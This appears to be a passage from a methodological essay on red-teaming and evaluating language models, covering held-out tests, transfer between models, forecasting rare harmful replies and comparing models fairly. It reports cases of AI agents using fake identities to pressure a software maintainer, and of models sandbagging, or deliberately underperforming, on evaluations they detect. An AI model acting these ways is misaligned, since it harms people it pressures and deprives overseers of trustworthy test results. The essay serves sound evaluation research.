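A more suitable search would start from long, ordinary conversations, including some that are repetitive and some with a frustrated user, and have the judge model read every reply. Even then, rare failures are hard to find by sampling. If a hostile reply occurred once in a million conversations, testers would need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An adaptive search could help if it learned which ordinary conversations made hostile replies more likely.

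In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. The persona test also covers this case poorly, because it gives an agent no accounts to control and no task that a maintainer might be blocking. As with flooding, a judge model that scores one message at a time could miss the harm, because it may come from several apparent strangers politely making the same demand.

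Testers could look for this behaviour by giving an agent an ordinary goal, a simulated maintainer who refuses to cooperate, and the ability to create accounts. AutoElicit is closer to this design than the persona test because it starts from harmless instructions to computer-use agents, but its simulated environment would still need a maintainer and accounts.

The persona test does better with another case that Brown and colleagues cite, a 2024 report by Jaclyn Diaz on AI-generated racist audio that spread misinformation in Baltimore. The test has no audio, but its elicited tasks include false accusations, so it could cover part of the incident by testing whether a model will write defamatory words to attribute to someone.

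Three well-known cases can't give a percentage for coverage. Suppose a method could find neither the Google message nor the pressure on the maintainer. Even if those two incidents were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the method's detection rate would be 78%. They aren't a random sample, because shocking or unusual cases are more likely to reach the news. A cruel message that one pupil asks a chatbot to write about another may never become public, and the persona test is well suited to finding that kind of failure.

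A larger comparison, with 20 or 30 incidents, would be more informative. Someone outside the project could collect the incidents and keep the list from the people who design the search, so that they can't write those incidents into the prompts. After the search, reviewers would mark each incident as found, possible but missed, or outside what the test could produce. More questions might recover the missed incidents, but those the test couldn't produce would need different inputs, tools or judging rules.

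## How far a confirmed failure carries

A confirmed failure shows what one version of a model did with one question under one set of conditions. Readers usually also want to know whether the model will fail on similar questions, whether other models fail too, and whether the failure happens to ordinary users. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, since a question that every model on the market fails may never come up in a real conversation.

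### New questions of the same kind

An elicited task is a prediction that the model will also fail on new questions that fit the task's description. The questions used to identify the task can't test this prediction, because the search selected them for producing failures and the description was then written to fit them.

In a held-out test, someone who has seen only the description writes new questions that fit it, along with matched controls that are as similar as possible but lack the feature the description names. A good candidate for this test is the hypothesis, from Brown and colleagues' politeness run, that GPT-4o-mini rates subtle sarcasm as neutral or polite. The writer would produce sarcastic remarks and rewrite each one as an open criticism with the same subject, language and length. Fluent speakers would rate all the remarks without seeing the model's answers, and the testers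 would drop any pair on which the speakers can't agree.

Suppose 60 pairs remain, and the target model gets 27 of the sarcastic remarks wrong and 12 of the controls. The failure rates are 45% and 20%, a difference of 25 points. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, the standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55/60 + 0.20 × 0.80/60) ≈ 0.082,

and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 41 points. Sarcasm does seem to make a failure more likely, though the effect could be modest or very large. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way would take about 157 pairs.

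The 45% may look disappointing beside a list made up entirely of failures, but it is the better guide to the next sarcastic remark.

The controls test whether sarcasm explains the failures. If the model failed on 45% of the sarcastic remarks and 43% of the controls, it would be bad at rating politeness in general, and mentioning sarcasm would add almost nothing to the description. If it failed on 20% of each, the original failures probably came from chance or from some detail that the description leaves out.

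Vague descriptions do badly in this test, as they should, because two people writing questions about "attention to detail" will produce almost unrelated sets. Using several writers also helps, because one person's sarcasm may always take the same form, and the interval above doesn't account for that. One of the writers can be a language model, preferably from a different developer than the profiler, as long as it receives only the description.

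Testers who check many descriptions will get some lucky results. If ten descriptions predict nothing, the chance that at least one gets an interval entirely above zero is about 22%. Testers should report the results for all ten, and they should test any description they present as a main finding on another set of new questions.

### Whether a description is about this model

A description can pass a held-out test and still be true of almost every model. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write summaries of how various models performed on a subject, then judged the summaries by three criteria:

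- specificity, or whether a card distinguishes its model from others
- faithfulness, or whether it reflects the model's real ability
- interpretability, which means that people find it relevant, informative and clear.

In the specificity test, another language model received two cards and two models' answers to a three-question quiz, and had to match them. Guessing would succeed half the time. In high-school mathematics, the matches were right 75% of the time. A simple baseline that ignores the cards and assigns the better quiz to the model with the higher overall score was right 72% of the time. Across seven subjects from MMLU, the cards beat this baseline by between zero and three percentage points.

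Most of what the cards contributed on these subjects could therefore be a general impression of which model is stronger. According to one card, Llama 3 8B "struggles with combinatorial concepts", which is probably true of most small models of its time. Many elicited tasks are described just as generally. A description such as "handling complex branching logic" needs a comparison with other models before it can be called specific to the target.

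The cards did better on questions about behaviour, such as whether a model would agree to a change in its own goals. Matches based on the cards were right 74% and 80% of the time on two sets of questions, against 56% and 60% for the baseline. This is mildly encouraging for harassment, where models may differ more in what they refuse than in what they can write. However, matches based on a few sample answers instead of the cards were right 90% and 95% of the time. Much of that advantage came from stock phrases that identified the model. When Yang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the answers and kept only the final choice, the cards did better than the samples. A matching test on harassment replies would need such identifying phrases removed first.

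The faithfulness measure tests whether cards lead to the right overall ranking of models. A judge model reads two cards and picks the better model, and the resulting ranking should agree with one based on the models' actual answers. A card could contain an invented weakness in probability theory and still lead to the right ranking, so the held-out test is a stricter check on any single sentence.

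Eighteen volunteers rated the cards above 4 out of 5 on average for interpretability. But each volunteer saw a question, the model's answer and the relevant part of the card side by side, so they were judging whether the card fit an answer they could already see. In a harder test of informativeness, people would predict which new questions a model will fail, with and without the card, and the measure would be how many more they get right with it.

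Brown and colleagues also tried giving the profiler report cards to work from. On TruthfulQA, the resulting questions were about as hard as those from their own profiles but took nearly twice as many model calls. The difficulty of the questions is weak evidence that either kind of profile is accurate, since a profiler can write hard questions from a mistaken description.

### Other models

Brown and colleagues report transfer results for TruthfulQA, using GPT-4o as the profiler, and for forecasting, using Llama 3.1 70B as the profiler. Questions written against stronger models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally caused failures in weaker ones, such as Llama 3.1 70B.

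Forecasting questions written against o1-mini were an exception. They were easier than questions written against much weaker models, despite o1-mini's strong benchmark scores. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini is a poor forecaster. The 2024 consistency tests support this, because o1-mini broke the conditional rule on more than half of ordinary question triples. The search's stopping rule may also have contributed, because a target that contradicts itself on ordinary questions will produce the required 30 high scores before the profiler has to write difficult questions. Predicting transfer depends on the target's strength in the particular domain.

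The later version of the paper also claims transfer for harassment, but the appendix it cites shows only forecasting results. The claim may well be true, though readers have no figures to check it against.

Transfer from strong models to weak ones is also easy to overestimate, because weak models fail more questions of almost every kind. If Llama fails 60% of the questions written against GPT-4o and 50% of the seed questions, the search has added ten percentage points. A fair report gives both numbers. It would also help to give Llama's failure rate on the generated questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. If that rate is also 60%, the generated questions are hard for Llama whether or not GPT-4o fails them.

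Faulty questions can make failures appear to transfer between models when they don't. For example, if 30 of 100 candidate failures have wrong answer keys and the testers give all 100 to two other models, those models will be marked wrong whenever they answer one of the 30 correctly.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the 70 sound questions | 28 (40%) | 7 (10%) |
| Marked wrong on the 30 faulty ones | 15 (50%) | 27 (90%) |
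| Apparent transfer | 43% | 34% |

The stronger model appears to share a third of the target's failures, but the real figure is 10%. It scores worse on the faulty questions because it gives the right answer more often, and the answer key marks that answer wrong. Someone reading a list like this could easily conclude that a weakness persists in every generation of models, when the repeated failures come from errors in the answer key.

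The same thing can happen without an answer key. Any forecaster that follows the text of the pole vault triple carefully would get a high violation score, because the joint question names the wrong competition. In a harassment test, if the judge model misclassifies one kind of harmless reply and several target models tend to give that reply, those models will all appear to have the same fault. Testers should therefore confirm the questions and the verdicts before measuring transfer, as the AutoElicit team did.

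### Why the top-ranked tasks may not transfer

The novelty ranking places tasks higher when they order the models in unexpected ways. A task that every model fails, with the weakest failing most, therefore ranks low, even though it may be the most widespread problem on the list. This makes the published top tens a poor sample for judging how often weaknesses carry over to other models.

A weaker model can also outperform a stronger one by chance. Suppose a task has ten questions, and that over many such questions the weaker model would fail 40% and the stronger one 30%. The stronger model will still fail more of the ten about 24% of the time. With dozens of tasks and several pairs of models to compare, a ranking based on these reversals will include some that are due only to chance.

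The ranking is still useful, because a developer learns more from an unexpected weakness in its own model than from one it already knew about. But the reversed order should be shown to hold on new questions before anyone publishes it, and a second ranking, by the number of models that fail, would help readers interested in common problems.

### Ordinary use

Prevalence is the share of ordinary conversations in which a failure occurs. A failure rate on questions selected for difficulty can't stand in for it, because nobody knows how often such questions come up. For one kind of request, the prevalence is

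(share of conversations containing the request) × (failure rate on the request).

A held-out test estimates the failure rate. The share has to come from records of how people use the model.

Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, and its model writes abuse 40% of the time when a user presents bullying as a therapeutic exercise. If one conversation in 100,000 contains such a request, the model writes 40 abusive replies a day. If one in 1,000 does, it writes 4,000 a day at the same 40% failure rate.

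For harassment, the share can also change quickly. Once a wording that works starts circulating among people who want to use it, last month's records will understate the problem. Usage records should be a steadier guide for forecasting, because few people are trying to make a model contradict itself about the 2028 Olympics. But a forecasting user normally asks for one probability, so the error in that forecast matters to them, not the contradiction.

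### Predicting rare failures from a small test

Even a representative test can miss failures that appear when many more people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a different team from AutoElicit's, try to predict such failures from a few hundred questions. They start from each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. This probability is very low for most questions, but the highest one in a set rises as the set grows, and the method extrapolates that rise to larger sets.

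1. Draw questions at random and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that reach it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of questions expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. In a simplified example with two points, one question in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. Between those points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in questions reduces −ln p to two thirds of its previous value.

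| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

A tester who stopped at 1,000 questions might see no failures, but someone among a million users would probably have a prompt that makes the model fail one time in four.

Many questions that each look safe can also add up to a large risk. If each question gets one reply, and question i produces a failure with probability pᵢ, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). For 100,000 questions at 0.001% each, that probability is 63%.

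Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous substances. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Estimates that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten.

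The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually accurate but occasionally too far off to be useful, and a single forecast includes nothing to show whether it is reliable. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

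Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities. Harassment can take many forms, so testing for it would require the approach used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which takes more computation because it draws 100 or more replies to each question and counts the failures. With that approach, forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time. That experiment identified failures by keyword, whereas a harassment test would rely on a judge model. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a question that never elicits harassment will appear to have an elicitation probability of 1%, and this error will hide the small differences from which the method extrapolates.

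The method's largest assumption is that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. This was guaranteed in the experiments, because the "deployment" questions came from the same generator as the test questions. The results are therefore good evidence for extrapolating from a small number of questions to a larger number of the same sort, but they provide no evidence for extrapolating from a red-teaming prompt to ordinary users, which Jones and colleagues say they did not study.

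Questions from an adaptive search break this assumption, as well as the one behind the Good–Turing estimate. As Jones and colleagues point out, optimising for a behaviour can turn up instances too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A tester who wants a forecast should start from a random sample of real conversations. The confirmed failures from the search can still help the tester decide which behaviour to look for in that sample.

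### What a test without failures shows

After repairing a weakness, a developer would naturally test the model again, hoping to find no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence such a result provides. The paper is a preprint from a security company's research lab, but the calculation is short enough to check.

Suppose the model's failure rate is either p or half of p. A run of n independent questions without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

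[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 questions and p at 1%, the result is 0.07, so even odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. With p at 0.1%, it is 0.77, and even odds become 1.3 to 1. A clean test of this size is therefore strong evidence about a fairly common failure but provides almost none about a rare one. The 50 or so questions from one run of task elicitation would give about 0.78 even with p at 1%.

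All this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, a behaviour usually called "sandbagging", which Brown and colleagues also mention. If a model recognises the test and then behaves the same way throughout, its replies are no longer independent evidence, and adding prompts stops helping.

Suppose, for example, that a risky model has a 30% chance of recognising the test and would then behave perfectly throughout. It would then have at least a 30% chance of producing a clean result. A tester who starts with even odds that the model is risky can therefore never get that probability below 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, from clean results alone, however many prompts the test has.

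A confirmed failure still counts if the model recognized that it was being tested, because it failed anyway. But recognizing tests could distort the failure rate in either direction. A model might refuse more often because the request looks like a test, or write abuse more readily because the victim looks invented.

Some of the personas look invented. One printed profile gives an income of $15,063.27. Brown and colleagues argue that their test is realistic because a harasser could learn personal details through chat, compile them by hand, or have an agent collect them. All three are plausible, but they would lead to different prompts. A school bully, for example, knows about a classmate's haircut and last boyfriend but not the exact household income.

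The direct check is to compare failure rates for the same victim and the same request when the prompt includes the full profile and when it includes only the few details a real user would be likely to mention. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks come closer to real use, but their failure rates do not measure how common failures are in that use either.

### Comparing two models

Running the 2025 questions on a newer model gives a biased measure of improvement, because an older model's failures determined which questions were kept. Comparisons on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks have the same bias. Chouldechova and colleagues treat attacks developed on the target itself and attacks transferred from another model as different conditions. A rerun of old questions compares the older model under the first condition with the newer model under the second. The paper's analogy is a medical trial that reports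 three-year survival for the standard treatment and two-year survival for the new one, figures that no sample size would make comparable.

A fairer rerun searches against both models with the same profiler and the same budget, then gives each model both sets of questions, using fresh answers throughout. The results might look like this:

| Questions written against | Older model fails | Newer model fails |
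|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 35% |
| Newer model | 40% | 55% |

Taken alone, the first row would suggest a large improvement and the second a decline. Averaged over both sets, the failure rates are 50% and 45%, so most of each gap came from the choice of target. These averages still describe only difficult questions, so a claim about typical behaviour needs another set that neither search influenced.

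The questions must also separate safer models from riskier ones. Kaur compares two attacks that both succeed against 90% of risky models. The first also succeeds against 10% of safe models, and the second against 85%. One failed attempt with the first attack is stronger evidence of safety than five failed attempts with the second. A test can therefore have a high attack success rate and still be nearly useless for comparing models.

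A report that compares two models should state:

- the exact version of each model, with its system prompt and sampling settings
- the written definition of failure, and the judge model's error rates on each target separately
- the population of requests that the questions represent, and how the testers drew them
- which model the search targeted, and how many attempts it made against each
- the number of tries per question, and whether one failure or an average decided the result
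- the counts behind every percentage, with an interval for the difference, after the removal of unsound questions.

Leaving out one of these can change the conclusion. Suppose two models each answer 400 harassment requests once, and the judge marks 62 failures for model A and 40 for model B. The failure rates are 15.5% and 10%, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 10 points, so B looks safer. Now suppose the judge raises no false alarms but catches 90% of A's failures and only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's insults are more polite. The corrected rates are about 17% and 14%, and the interval for the difference is roughly −3 to 9 points, so either model could be the safer one.
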